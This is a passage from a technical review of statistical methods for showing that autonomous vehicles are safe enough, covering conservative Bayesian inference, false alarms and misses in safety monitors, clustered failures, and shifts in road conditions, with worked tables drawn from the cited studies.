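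These results make an error probability of exactly zero hard to believe, so they support a tiny floor. They give much less support to a higher floor, which would shorten recovery after a failure. Today's detectors miss pedestrians, but this does not rule out a future detector that makes fewer than one error in a million. Benchmark errors may also differ from the failures being assessed. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may find them in the next, and two people who label an image differently may still agree that the car should stop.

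Salako and Muhammad advise unsure assessors to lower the floor, to zero if necessary, and check how much the conclusion changes.

### Does the prior assume the conclusion?

Before any testing, an assessor with θ = 0.9 is 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and therefore at least 90% confident that it is as safe as one. The 69 million test miles raise the worst-case confidence in the second claim from 90% to 95%. A critic can fairly object that the prior assumed most of the conclusion. The assessor also started with a far stronger claim than the one they set out to prove, and no feasible road test could check that stronger claim. Zhao and colleagues concede that how to support such strong beliefs still "requires investigation".

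They reply that CBI opens the assumption to scrutiny. It helps developers see where the evidence falls short of the claim and what evidence they still need. If several values of θ are defensible, the assessor can try them all. The table gives the worst-case confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver.

| θ | After 69 million miles without a death | After 275 million | After 500 million |
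|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 68% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

After 69 million miles, the result depends almost entirely on which assessor chose θ. After 500 million, all five assessors are more than 95% confident. Sensitivity analysis therefore settles the dispute only once the fleet has driven far enough to convince a sceptic, when a strong prior is no longer needed. A strong prior reduces the miles required, but at those lower mileages the result depends on the disputed θ.

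The reply therefore succeeds in defending CBI as transparent, since a regulator can challenge one stated number much more easily than the hidden shape of a whole distribution, but it does not justify the number. CBI takes the 90% confidence as given and is conservative only about how the remaining 10% is spread, so calling the result "conservative" may make it sound more cautious than it is.

A developer who wants to stop testing at 69 million miles instead of 476 million needs design evidence that can replace the other 407 million miles. For fatal crashes, the most promising evidence is a proof that a simple monitor is fault-free. That proof would be enough only if the monitor's sensors and specification were equally trustworthy, and if the crashes it cannot prevent were rare enough for the goal to be achievable.

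## Does it matter which kind of mistake a perception or monitoring component makes?

A safety monitor can fail in two ways. It can stop a safe manoeuvre, which is a false alarm, or allow a dangerous one, which is a miss. The calculations so far have counted all failures equally.

According to *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a false alarm can make the car brake needlessly, while a miss can mean it fails to brake when it should. A miss is usually worse, but false alarms can also hurt people. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, warn that hard braking may cause a rear-end collision with the car behind. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, list 18 actual collisions and minor contacts in about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix. In 14 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo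 was stationary in eight of those 14, so needless braking explains at most some of them.

Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) point out that a monitor can avoid misses by always raising the alarm. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore proposes three separate scores: the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains, and the system performance lost to its interventions.

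In their August 2026 study of data detail, Salako and Muhammad instead give both kinds of error equal weight and assess a claim about their total probability. They ask whether an assessor who knows only the number of errors, and not their kinds, can still reach a conservative conclusion about that total. The answer depends on whether any errors have occurred yet.

### Labelling each decision

To count false alarms and misses, an analyst has to compare each of the monitor's decisions with the right answer. Salako and Muhammad illustrate this with an invented log in which a car closes on an object at about 7.4 metres per second.

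| Decision | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Monitor | Right answer | Basis for the right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 14.9 | 24.6 | allow | allow | observed | correct |
| 418 | 15.1 | 23.9 | intervene | intervene | reconstructed | correct |
| 419 | 14.9 | 23.1 | intervene | intervene | reconstructed | correct |
| 420 | 14.8 | 22.4 | intervene | allow | reconstructed | false alarm |
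| 421 | 14.6 | 21.6 | allow | allow | observed | correct |
| 422 | 14.5 | 20.9 | allow | intervene | observed | miss |

Decision 418 does not count towards the assessment because the car was going slightly faster than the 10 to 15 metres per second the claim covers.

The analyst can label a decision from the recorded events alone only if the monitor allowed the manoeuvre and nothing interfered afterwards. Otherwise the analyst has to reconstruct the outcome. The distances imply that these decisions are about a tenth of a second apart, so the label for decision 417 is valid only if the interventions immediately after it did not affect the outcome being judged.

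Waymo faced the same problem when its human operators took over from the software. Schwall and colleagues describe how it reconstructed the missing outcome. Engineers ran the same software version the car had been using on the recorded sensor data to simulate where the car would have gone. They then checked whether its path overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users. An overlap did not prove that they would have collided, because the other road user might have reacted, for example by slowing down behind the car. In those cases, the engineers replaced that road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake and swerve. The simulations showed no contact in more than 99.9% of the takeovers, but the rest accounted for 29 of the 47 contacts in the paper, more than real driving did. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

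In a simulator, researchers can replay the whole trip. Terrosi and colleagues first recorded trips without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the recorded actions with the monitor on, logged its alerts, and let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, because an early false alarm might otherwise slow the car enough that it never met the hazard. They counted any earlier alert as false. The monitor prevented between 54% and 76% of the crashes, depending on the controller and the traffic, and raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of the safe frames, or one every 10 to 25 seconds at ten frames a second. Both results depend partly on the two-second limit.

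In *Independent Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications*, Nodine, Stevens and colleagues (2015) studied cars on real roads in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The cars exchanged radio messages and warned their drivers of danger. Using video and data recorded ten times a second, the researchers judged about two thirds of the forward-collision warnings to be false and found no missed ones. For a warning about cross traffic at junctions, a software change cut the false share from 61% to 6%. They also found eleven possible misses for this warning.

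Misses are harder to find than false alarms. The 127 drivers of the fully equipped cars received 2,454 urgent alerts, which analysts could review one by one. To find a miss, they had to search 792 million lines of data for moments when an alert should have sounded and did not. A monitor's recorded miss rate can therefore look low simply because nobody found the misses.

### Four theorems

Write F for the unknown probability that a decision is a false alarm and M for the probability that it is a miss. The claim is that their total, F + M, is at most p. As before, the assessor has prior confidence θ that the total meets a stricter engineering goal, ε. If the log shows i false alarms and j misses in n decisions, the likelihood is

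Fⁱ Mʲ (1 − F − M)ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁻ʲ

If it shows only that k errors occurred, the likelihood is

(F + M)ᵏ (1 − F − M)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The assessor may also have stated either a total floor, meaning that F + M cannot be below p_l, or separate floors, meaning that F and M each have a smallest possible value. The two kinds of log and two kinds of floor give four cases, and Salako and Muhammad prove a theorem for each.

| | Total floor only | Separate floors |
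|---|---|---|
| Kinds of error not recorded | Theorem 1: confidence can recover after an error | Theorem 2: confidence can recover after an error |
| Kinds of error recorded | Theorem 3: confidence falls to zero and stays there | Theorem 4: confidence can recover, but may take far longer |

In every case the worst prior contains one good monitor and one bad one, as in Zhao and colleagues' theorem for a single type of error. But each monitor now has two error probabilities, so finding the worst prior also involves choosing which errors the good monitor makes.

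This choice makes no difference as long as nothing has failed. Both likelihoods then reduce to (1 − F − M)ⁿ, which depends only on the total F + M, and all four theorems give the same confidence.

### After one error

Suppose the monitor has raised one false alarm, and the assessor has stated only a total floor. The stated beliefs allow a good monitor that sometimes misses but never raises a false alarm, and the worst-case prior puts all of θ on that monitor. The false alarm then rules it out, leaving only the bad monitor, so no later run of correct decisions can restore any confidence. A single miss has the same effect, because the worst-case prior then puts all of θ on a good monitor that never misses.

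Hardly any assessor believes that a monitor can never make one kind of error, but a floor on total error does not rule this out. If the assessor has evidence for a separate floor on each kind of error, such as the benchmark results discussed earlier, those floors rule it out and confidence can recover.

Salako and Muhammad calculate how long this takes in an example adapted from the vehicle study, with 90% prior confidence, a goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors per decision and floors of 10⁻¹⁵. The monitor makes n₁ correct decisions, and the assessor adopts the strictest claim that these support with 95% confidence. Then one error occurs. If the log records its kind, Theorem 4 gives the number of further correct decisions as approximately

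n₂ = n₁ × ln(p / floor) / 0.747

where the floor is the one for the kind of error that occurred. The 0.747 is the logarithm of 2.1, the factor by which the first n₁ decisions had raised the odds. The error divides the odds by p/floor, and the monitor has to earn that factor back at the same slow rate.

| Correct decisions before the error | Further decisions, kind not recorded | Further decisions, kind recorded |
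|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 1.49 billion | 1.50 billion |
| 1 billion | 16 billion | 18 billion |
| 20 billion | 66 billion | 320 billion |
| 100 billion | 8.9 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| 900 billion | 9.1 billion | 14 trillion |

The last row is close to a case that Salako and Muhammad single out, in which recovery after an error takes about 10¹³ decisions, three orders of magnitude more than when the analysis ignores the kind of error. A thousand monitors, each making ten decisions a second day and night, would complete the first 900 billion decisions in just under three years. After one error, they would need another 11 days if the analysis ignores the kind of error, and another 44 years if it takes the kind into account.

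The gap arises because a long clean record supports a claim very close to the goal. If nobody recorded the kind of error, the worst case is then a good monitor exactly at the goal and a bad one less than 1% worse. Both make errors almost equally often, so one error barely helps the assessor tell them apart. If the log shows a false alarm, the good monitor in the worst case can have the same total error rate, but with almost all its errors being misses. A false alarm is about 110,000 times more likely from the bad monitor than from this good one.

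The length of the recovery therefore depends strongly on the floor for the observed kind of error. Lowering that floor by a factor of ten adds about three times the length of the original clean record to the recovery. An assessor who sets a very low floor for misses, because the designers made the monitor extremely cautious, will need the longest recovery if the monitor does miss something.

### When the log omits the kind of error

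An assessor often has only a count. Applying Theorem 1 or 2 to that count can give higher confidence than the same assessor would have with a complete log, even though both theorems assume the worst about the prior.

For any one prior, the confidence based on a bare count of errors is a weighted average of the confidences for each possible split into false alarms and misses, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The worst-case confidence for the bare count is therefore at least as high as that for the least favourable split, and usually higher. To correct for this, Salako and Muhammad calculate the worst-case confidence for every possible split and report the lowest.

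Two errors can be two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a monitor errs at most once in 10,000 decisions, and wants to claim that it errs at most once in 5,000. The floor for each kind of error is 1 in 100,000. The theorems give the following worst-case confidence in the claim.

| Decisions, including two errors | Kinds not recorded | One of each | Both the same kind |
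|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 89% | 89% | 23% |
| 50,000 | 99.7% | 99.2% | 79% |
| 75,000 | 99.98% | 99.93% | 98% |

Confidence is lowest when both errors are of the same kind, because a good monitor that mostly makes the other kind is unlikely to produce them. Two false alarms and two misses give the same result here only because the floors are equal. If the floors differed, two errors of the kind with the lower floor would give the lower confidence.

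An assessor who ignores the kinds of error reaches 95% after about 30,000 decisions, while one who applies the remedy needs about 66,000. At ten decisions a second, the difference is about an hour of driving, so the remedy is practical for a modest claim about a component. With only a total floor, however, the remedy gives zero after any error, because every split includes at least one error of a known kind.

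A developer can also gain a lot of confidence by checking which kind of mistake each error was. Salako and Muhammad's sample log contains 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. With the beliefs above, that record gives 88% confidence. If the log recorded four errors but not their kinds, an assessor applying the remedy would have to allow for all four being the same kind, and the confidence would be 1%. An analyst could raise it to 88% by establishing what happened in the four incidents. Without that information, it would take more than 65,000 further correct decisions.

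One can reasonably object to calling the result from a bare count too optimistic, because an assessor who doesn't know the kinds of error is entitled to average over them, and Theorems 1 and 2 correctly give the worst case for what that assessor knows. The total-floor example strengthens this objection. Before learning the kind of a single error, the assessor may have 95% worst-case confidence, yet it will drop to zero whether the error turns out to be a false alarm or a miss. Researchers in imprecise probability call this dilation. It happens because the worst prior for a false alarm differs from the worst prior for a miss. Under any single prior, confidence could not drop in both cases.

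Taking the minimum confidence over all splits between kinds of error removes a developer's incentive to record less, which is probably reason enough for a regulator to use it. A developer whose monitor had missed four dangers would have 1% confidence with a complete log and 88% with a log that left out the kinds of error. A regulator that accepted the second figure would reward the less complete log.

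### From errors to harm

A monitor can have a low total error probability and still miss every danger. If one decision in 10,000 involves a real danger, a monitor that allows everything has no false alarms and an error probability of exactly 1 in 10,000, which meets the goal in the two-error example. F and M are probabilities per decision, so where danger is rare, M can be tiny even if the monitor misses most dangers. A safety claim therefore needs a separate limit on the proportion of dangerous cases that the monitor misses. Salako and Muhammad say their method can be extended to such measures, but the four theorems do not cover them.

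The numbers in their example are also illustrative. They invented the log and state that the targets are neither derived from the car industry's strictest integrity level nor calibrated to vehicle hazards. The earlier vehicle study used the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ as a probability of death per mile, but here it is a probability of error per decision. At ten decisions a second and 30 miles per hour, it allows one monitor error in about 7.6 million miles. The death rate would be 12 times the human rate if every error killed somebody, but about 1/800 of the human rate if one in 10,000 did. They don't estimate what fraction of errors would be fatal.

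Salako and Muhammad also assume that every label is correct. In a log with four errors among 50,000 decisions, an analyst who wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 of the correct decisions as errors would raise the count from four to about nine. An overlooked miss would make the monitor look better than it is.

The calculations also treat decisions as independent, an assumption that Salako and Muhammad test separately. The calculations cover only one narrow set of driving conditions and one software version. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a way to combine evidence across conditions. They divide the operational design domain into situations, estimate each component's performance separately in each situation, and weight these estimates by how often the situations occur to get a risk estimate for each component. To convert that estimate into injuries per mile, an assessor would still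 need a model of how errors lead to collisions, such as the one *MTBF Model for AVs* proposes for perception.

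## Is the result still conservative when road conditions vary or failures cluster?

CBI protects an assessor against a bad choice of prior, but it assumes that the model of how failures arise is correct. Every result so far uses the independent-trials model, which can make even the worst case too optimistic if failures cluster or if some roads are far more dangerous than others.

### Clustered failures

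*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* reviews several reasons why software failures cluster. A program that fails on certain inputs often receives many of them in a row, for example when a car drives through fog for ten minutes. A failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and make the next one more likely, or the surroundings can become steadily more demanding.

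Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, replace independent trials with a model that Klotz published in 1973. It has two unknowns: the overall failure probability, x, and the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another, λ. If λ equals x, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, which statisticians call positive dependence. If it is smaller, a failure makes another one less likely on the next trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is

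(1 − x) [1 − x(1 − λ)/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose failures are rare, with probability x per trial, and each failure is followed by another with probability λ. The probability of n clean trials is then close to e^(−nx(1 − λ)), so they provide about as much evidence as n(1 − λ) independent trials. Runs of failures have an average length of 1/(1 − λ), so a monitor whose errors come in runs averaging ten needs about ten times as many correct decisions to support the same claim as one whose errors are independent.

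In the extreme case where λ = 1, the system fails on every trial or on none. Salako and Zhao point out that a system with a failure probability just above 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length, so a longer test provides no more evidence.

Fatal crashes don't behave like this, but the same mathematics describes a flawed test. The test cases may all be easy, or the people checking the results may overlook failures. A bad system can then run indefinitely without a recorded failure.

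### Stating a doubt about independence

An assessor rarely knows λ, but may be able to say how likely clustering is. In Salako and Zhao's theorem, the assessor gives a complete prior for the failure probability, a probability that outcomes are positively dependent, and a probability that they are negatively dependent. The method then finds the least favourable way to combine these beliefs.

Their examples concern a protection system that may fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. They try three priors, which give 60%, 63% and 83% confidence in this bound before testing, and assign 5% probability to each type of dependence. For the 63% prior, their formula gives the following confidence.

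| Demands without a failure | Independence assumed | 5% doubt of each type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 17% |

Confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, even though the system never fails. A very long clean record is improbable for any given small failure probability, but remains almost certain for a system with λ = 1. The 5% prior probability of clustering therefore comes to dominate the posterior as the record grows. Doubt about negative dependence has almost no effect, because the test contains no failures for such dependence to influence.

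*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* drops the need for a complete prior. The assessor states only the usual beliefs about the goal and the floor, plus the two probabilities of dependence. Write φ for the probability of positive dependence. If φ is no more than 1 − θ, the worst-case confidence after n clean miles is approximately

θe^(−nε) / [θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ − φ)e^(−np) + φ]

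The only sizeable new term is the φ at the end. It accounts for a vehicle that is slightly worse than the bound and has perfectly correlated outcomes, a case that further driving cannot rule out. A 1% doubt gives the following results for the human fatality rate and a goal a hundred times stricter.

| Miles without a death | θ = 0.9, independent | θ = 0.9, 1% doubt | θ = 0.1, independent | θ = 0.1, 1% doubt |
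|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 95% | 94% | 19% | 19% |
| 476 million | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 86% |
| 1 billion | over 99.9% | 99% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 27.5 billion | over 99.9% | 82% | over 99.9% | 33% |
| 100 billion | over 99.9% | 0.2% | over 99.9% | 0.02% |

The collapse in the last two rows matters little in practice for road deaths, because it begins only when the fleet has driven so far that even a vehicle at the goal would probably have killed somebody. The ceiling matters much more, because confidence cannot exceed θ/(θ + φ) however far the fleet drives. An assessor who wants 95% confidence therefore needs a doubt φ below θ/19. That allows up to 4.7% when prior confidence is strong but only 0.5% when θ = 0.1, and an assessor that sceptical about the vehicle is unlikely to be 99.5% sure that its failures don't cluster.

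### When independence is a safe assumption

According to the formula, the doubt can be ignored only if φ is small compared with θ and the test is short enough that a system at the goal would not be expected to fail. Outside those limits, a tiny change in φ can make the bound useless. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives an example with 100,000 clean tests, 99% confidence and a goal of 1 failure in 100,000. If the tests are assumed to be independent, they support a bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The published figures correspond to 70% prior confidence. At that value, a 0.2% doubt about clustering raises the bound only to 6.2 × 10⁻⁵, but a 0.35% doubt raises it to 0.1 or more.

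Doubt about independence matters less for a system that may be fault-free. Such a system would pass every test, so a long clean record never counts against it. In the same example, with fault-freeness as the goal, the bound is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ under independence and about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ with a 0.35% doubt. But confidence still has a ceiling, which is 93% with 70% prior confidence in fault-freeness and a 5% doubt about clustering. This helps with a simple protection system but not a whole vehicle, whose lowest achievable failure rate is above zero. A protection system's state may also reset between rare demands, which is a good reason to expect independence.

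Surprisingly, a few failures can remove the ceiling on confidence. Perfectly correlated trials would all have the same outcome, so a mix of failures and successes rules out perfect correlation. The worst case then has to move to a less extreme λ, and enough failure-free driving afterwards can in principle bring confidence close to 100%. This takes a great deal of driving, and more if the failures were consecutive. However, worst-case confidence stays at zero if the failures were isolated and the assessor had put at least as much prior probability on clustering as on meeting the goal. It also stays at zero if the failures were consecutive and the assessor had put at least that much prior probability on negative dependence.

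An assessor can escape the paradox without seeing any failures. Confidence collapses only if runs of failures can be any length. If the assessor can justify a limit below p/ε on their average length, a clean record becomes improbable faster for the bad vehicle than for the good one, and confidence rises towards 100%. In the road example, p/ε is 100 consecutive miles with a death in each, and anyone would accept that the average run is shorter than that. For a monitor making ten decisions a second, the same limit is ten seconds of continuous error, which is much harder to rule out.

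### A monitor with long bad spells

Salako and Muhammad (August 2026) apply the same idea to a monitor that can raise false alarms or miss dangers. In their Markov chain, the probabilities of a correct decision, a false alarm and a miss all depend on the previous outcome. The goal is at most 1 error in 10,000 decisions, the claimed bound is 1 in 100, and the floor for each kind of error is 10⁻⁹. The assessor also states the probability that decisions are independent.

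As correct decisions accumulate, worst-case confidence in the bound first rises for every assessor, then falls towards zero for all except the one who is certain of independence. The less an assessor trusts independence, the lower the confidence. If an assessor is nearly sure of both independence and the goal, the results stay close to those of the independent model for longer.

A bad monitor could produce such a record if its errors clustered. Suppose a monitor is wrong 2% of the time, twice what the claim allows. If its errors were independent, it would make one every 50 decisions on average, and a short test would expose it. But if it worked perfectly except in low sun, when it was wrong for 10,000 decisions in a row, or about 17 minutes, the gaps between these spells would average 490,000 decisions, or nearly 14 hours of driving. A test of 100,000 consecutive decisions would probably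 contain no errors.

The obvious remedy is to spread the test over separate drives. Under the Klotz model, m independent drives provide at least as much evidence as m independent decisions, however strongly outcomes cluster within each drive. By the rule of three, 300 independent drives without a failure would therefore give 95% classical confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. The drives would have to differ in weather, time of day and route, since 300 drives on the same sunny afternoon would provide little more evidence than one. This guarantee has no practical use for a bound of 1 in 100 million, because it would require 300 million independent drives, which nobody can make.

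### When the mix of conditions changes

Even if failures are independent within each kind of condition, such as low sun or fog, the overall failure probability changes with the operational profile, as it did for the detector on rainy nights.

Suppose the expected pfm is 10⁻⁸ in easy conditions and 10⁻⁶ in hard ones. If 1% of the miles are hard, the overall pfm is

0.99 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.99 × 10⁻⁸

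If the share of hard miles rises to 10%, the failure rate becomes 1.09 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, about 5.5 times the earlier rate. This deterioration could easily go unnoticed, because the chance of seeing no failures over ten million miles in the new mix is 34%. If none occurred, a CBI assessor who knows only the total mileage would count those miles as evidence of safety.

In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) builds a model that accounts for varying road conditions. He calls inference from total miles and total accidents "black-box" and his own model "white-box". His model has a separate prior for the accident probability in each operating condition, and another for the share of driving done in each condition. Miles driven in a condition update both priors.

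His invented example has five conditions. The accident priors are Beta distributions with parameters (2, 299), (2, 800), (2, 1,500), (2, 1,000) and (1, 400). A Beta(a, b) distribution has a mean of a/(a + b), so the mean of the first prior is about 2 accidents in 300 miles. The prior for the profile carries as much weight as 100 observed miles, split 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10 across the conditions. Five identical cars then drive 100 miles each without an accident.

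| Condition | Expected accidents per 1,000 miles, before | Expected share of driving, before | Miles driven | Expected accidents per 1,000 miles, after | Expected share of driving, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 10% | 127 | 4.7 | 22.8% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 10% | 123 | 2.2 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 40% | 109 | 1.2 | 24.8% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 30% | 76 | 1.9 | 17.7% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10% | 65 | 2.1 | 12.5% |

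The expected accident rate falls in every condition. But the cars spent much more time than expected in condition 1, the most dangerous, so the expected overall rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. In a second scenario, one car has two accidents, one in condition 1 and one in condition 2, and the expected overall rate rises to 3.22.

A black-box update cannot account for the change in conditions, and after 500 clean miles it lowers the expected rate. Popov says that it is also more optimistic than the prior after the two accidents, which is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Two accidents in 500 miles is a rate of 4 per 1,000, well above the prior average of 2.29, so the update should make the estimate roughly 10% worse. His main point still holds, because his own model makes the estimate 40% worse, so the black-box update is still much more optimistic.

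### Is CBI too optimistic or too brittle?

Popov then tests CBI on the same two records, with a floor of 1 accident per 100,000 miles. He takes θ from his own prior, which gives a 3% chance that the overall accident rate is at most 1 per 1,000 miles, a 41% chance that it is at most 2, and an 82% chance that it is at most 3.

In his April 2026 keynote, Popov reports that CBI is slightly more optimistic than his model after 500 clean miles, but too conservative to be of practical use after two accidents. He concludes that CBI looks for the most cautious answer while starting from a "wrong" model, and that it is too "brittle" for practical safety assessment because one or two accidents destroy the claim.

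His priors are simple enough for us to check both criticisms. The table gives the confidence that the overall rate is at most 3 accidents per 1,000 miles. The figures for his model after the test are approximate. In the second row, CBI uses only the 82% belief, with the goal set equal to the bound. In the third, it uses all three beliefs.

| Method | Before the test | 500 miles, no accident | 500 miles, two accidents |
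|---|---|---|---|
| Popov's five-condition model | 82% | about 75% | about 47% |
| CBI with one belief | 82% | 82% | 0.02% |
| CBI with three beliefs | 82% | 86% | 68% |

With one belief, CBI is as brittle as Popov says. The worst case puts the full 82% probability on a nearly perfect vehicle, for which two accidents in 500 miles would be almost impossible. But his prior contains far more information than that one number. If we add the beliefs about 1 and 2 accidents per 1,000 miles, most of the good vehicles must have a rate between 1 and 3 per 1,000 miles, and two accidents no longer rule them out. The brittleness therefore comes mainly from using too few beliefs. Popov's criticism is fair for the two-belief version used in most of the vehicle studies, where a single death has the same effect.

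The criticism that the model is wrong is better supported. With three beliefs, CBI gives more optimistic results than the five-condition model on both records, by about 11 percentage points on the record with no accidents and 21 on the record with two. Adding more beliefs about the overall rate cannot fix this, because the missing information is about where the cars drove.

Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI would have been conservative here too if it had taken the operating conditions into account. CBI guarantees that no prior consistent with the stated beliefs gives a lower answer for the same evidence and statistical model. Popov's model uses more detailed evidence and a different likelihood, so the guarantee does not cover a comparison with it. They see the same problem in their own work on failure types, where ignoring the kind of error can make the result too optimistic.

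This defence of the theorem is correct, but it is less convincing as a defence of how people might use the theorem. The published vehicle results rely on total miles alone, and a regulator told that a result is "conservative" will probably assume that it allows for bad weather. An assessor who uses those results has to show separately that the test miles had the same mix of conditions as future use.

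One weakness of Popov's model is that it treats the test miles as a sample of future driving. This makes sense for a fleet already in normal service. But during development, engineers may deliberately test cars in difficult conditions to learn more about them, and the model would then predict that customers will drive in those conditions too. If the original profile still applied, the 500 clean miles would have lowered the expected rate from 2.29 to 1.95. If the mix of conditions in the test was the true profile from the start, the rate before the test should have been 3.22, and the clean miles lowered it to 2.55. The clean miles are evidence in the vehicle's favor under either profile, and the apparent deterioration comes from changing the profile halfway through.

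The model is also not conservative about its priors. It requires a complete distribution for every condition, and it assumes that accidents in one condition provide no evidence about the risk in the others, although a fault in the braking software could affect the risk in all five.

An assessor can apply CBI to each condition separately, but this takes many more miles. With independent beliefs about five conditions, 99% confidence in each gives 95% confidence in all five. At θ = 0.9, it takes 222 million miles without a death to show with 99% confidence that the fatality rate is no worse than the human rate. Five conditions would need 1.1 billion miles, compared with 69 million for the pooled claim at 95% confidence. Accepting a looser bound in rare conditions would reduce the total.

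### One fleet, different cars

Separating conditions also shows that a fleet average may not describe any particular car. In the keynote, Popov describes a hybrid method that estimates the accident probability in each condition from the whole fleet's data, and each car's profile of conditions from its own mileage.

In the example without accidents, the first car drove mostly in condition 3 and the third mostly in conditions 1 and 2. The hybrid method gives them expected rates of about 1.9 and 2.6 accidents per 1,000 miles, so one is 36% more dangerous to use even though their software and accident records are identical. A manufacturer could restrict only that car or warn its users, instead of grounding the fleet or relying on a fleet average that hides the car's higher risk.

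### Estimating failure by situation

The CUBICS method of Herd and colleagues applies the same approach to individual components such as a pedestrian detector. In their simplified example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night divide the operating domain into eight situations. For each one, the method keeps an "opinion" about whether the component works, expressed in Subjective Logic, a calculus that separates belief from uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, and with the usual weight of 2 for the starting uncertainty, the opinion consists of

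belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

After eight successes and no failures, belief is 0.8 and uncertainty is 0.2. Splitting the uncertainty evenly between success and failure gives an expected success rate of 90%, the same as ordinary Bayesian inference with a uniform prior. Engineers can use the separate uncertainty figure to find situations that lack data. For example, a detector might have a good average but almost no evidence from windy, rainy nights.

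The car may not be able to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns a 70% probability to rain, CUBICS counts a correct detection as 0.7 of a success in rain and 0.3 of a success in dry weather. It divides failures in the same way, so if the car recognizes the weather poorly, good situations look worse than they are and bad ones look better.

Herd and colleagues tested the method on an invented case with known failure rates, and on an object detector trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. They report that, for detecting people, the method reveals local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single pooled failure rate hides.

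CUBICS addresses Popov's complaint about pooled data, but it lacks CBI's protection against a bad prior. It also calculates how often combined situations occur by treating their features as independent. If it rains 10% of the time and is windy 20% of the time, the method estimates that rain and wind occur together 2% of the time. If it is always windy when it rains, the true figure is 10%, and the method gives the worst situation a fifth of the weight it should have. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of features. Five features with four values each produce 1,024 situations, so 50,000 decisions would provide fewer than 50 for each on average.

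### When the test mix differs from the real one

An assessor may know how often each condition occurs in use, but have test data with a different mix. Bishop and Povyakalo have derived a conservative classical bound for this problem. For a record without failures, a bound of this kind follows in a few lines. Suppose the tests cover nᵢ miles in condition i, and a share qᵢ of real driving takes place there. At 95% confidence the overall pfm is at most

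3.0 × the largest value of qᵢ/nᵢ

A test has at least a 5% chance of producing no failures only if the expected number of failures, Σ nᵢxᵢ, is no more than 3.0. Within that limit, the overall failure probability in use, Σ qᵢxᵢ, is highest when all the risk lies in the condition with the fewest test miles relative to its use. If the test miles are divided among conditions in the same proportions as real use, every qᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/n and the bound is the ordinary 3/n.

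Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, 1% of them in hard conditions. If real use has the same mix, this record shows that the fleet's fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. If 10% of real driving is in hard conditions, the upper bound on the fatality rate is ten times higher, because only 2.75 million test miles cover those conditions. To restore the original bound, the fleet needs about 25 million more miles, all in hard conditions and without a death, rather than ten times its total mileage.

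The mismatch also matters when the tests are harder than real use. Popov's five cars drove 500 miles without an accident, which would support a bound of 6 accidents per 1,000 miles if their mix of conditions matched real driving. The bound is about 12 for the profile he started with, because the cars drove only 76 miles in condition 4, which makes up 30% of that profile. Testing in difficult conditions therefore cannot replace testing in common ones unless the assessor can argue that the vehicle is at least as safe in the easier conditions.

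If the assessor isn't sure of the real profile, they can use the highest plausible share for each condition and the bound still holds. This doesn't help with conditions that the tests never covered. If one mile in a thousand is driven in such a condition, the record can't rule out a failure on every one of those miles, so the bound can't be lower than 1 in 1,000, however many failure-free miles the fleet has driven elsewhere.

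## Can past safe driving support a new software version, a new city or a larger fleet?

Developers often retrain learned components, and each retraining changes the software that drove the earlier miles. A company could count all the old miles towards the new version, but the retrained network may have lost some of its abilities. Starting again from zero would waste evidence. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, comes close to requiring a fresh start, because it accepts past operation only from an identical system under identical conditions. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) suggests that this may be too strict, since a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does.

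How much the earlier miles should count depends on how confident the assessor is that the change did not reduce safety. Zhao and colleagues express that confidence as one extra number.

### A belief that links the old version to the new

Write X for the pfm of the old version and Y for that of the new one. The assessor has the usual prior confidence θ that the old version meets the engineering goal, sets a floor for both versions, and adds one belief:

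Pr(Y ≤ X) = φ

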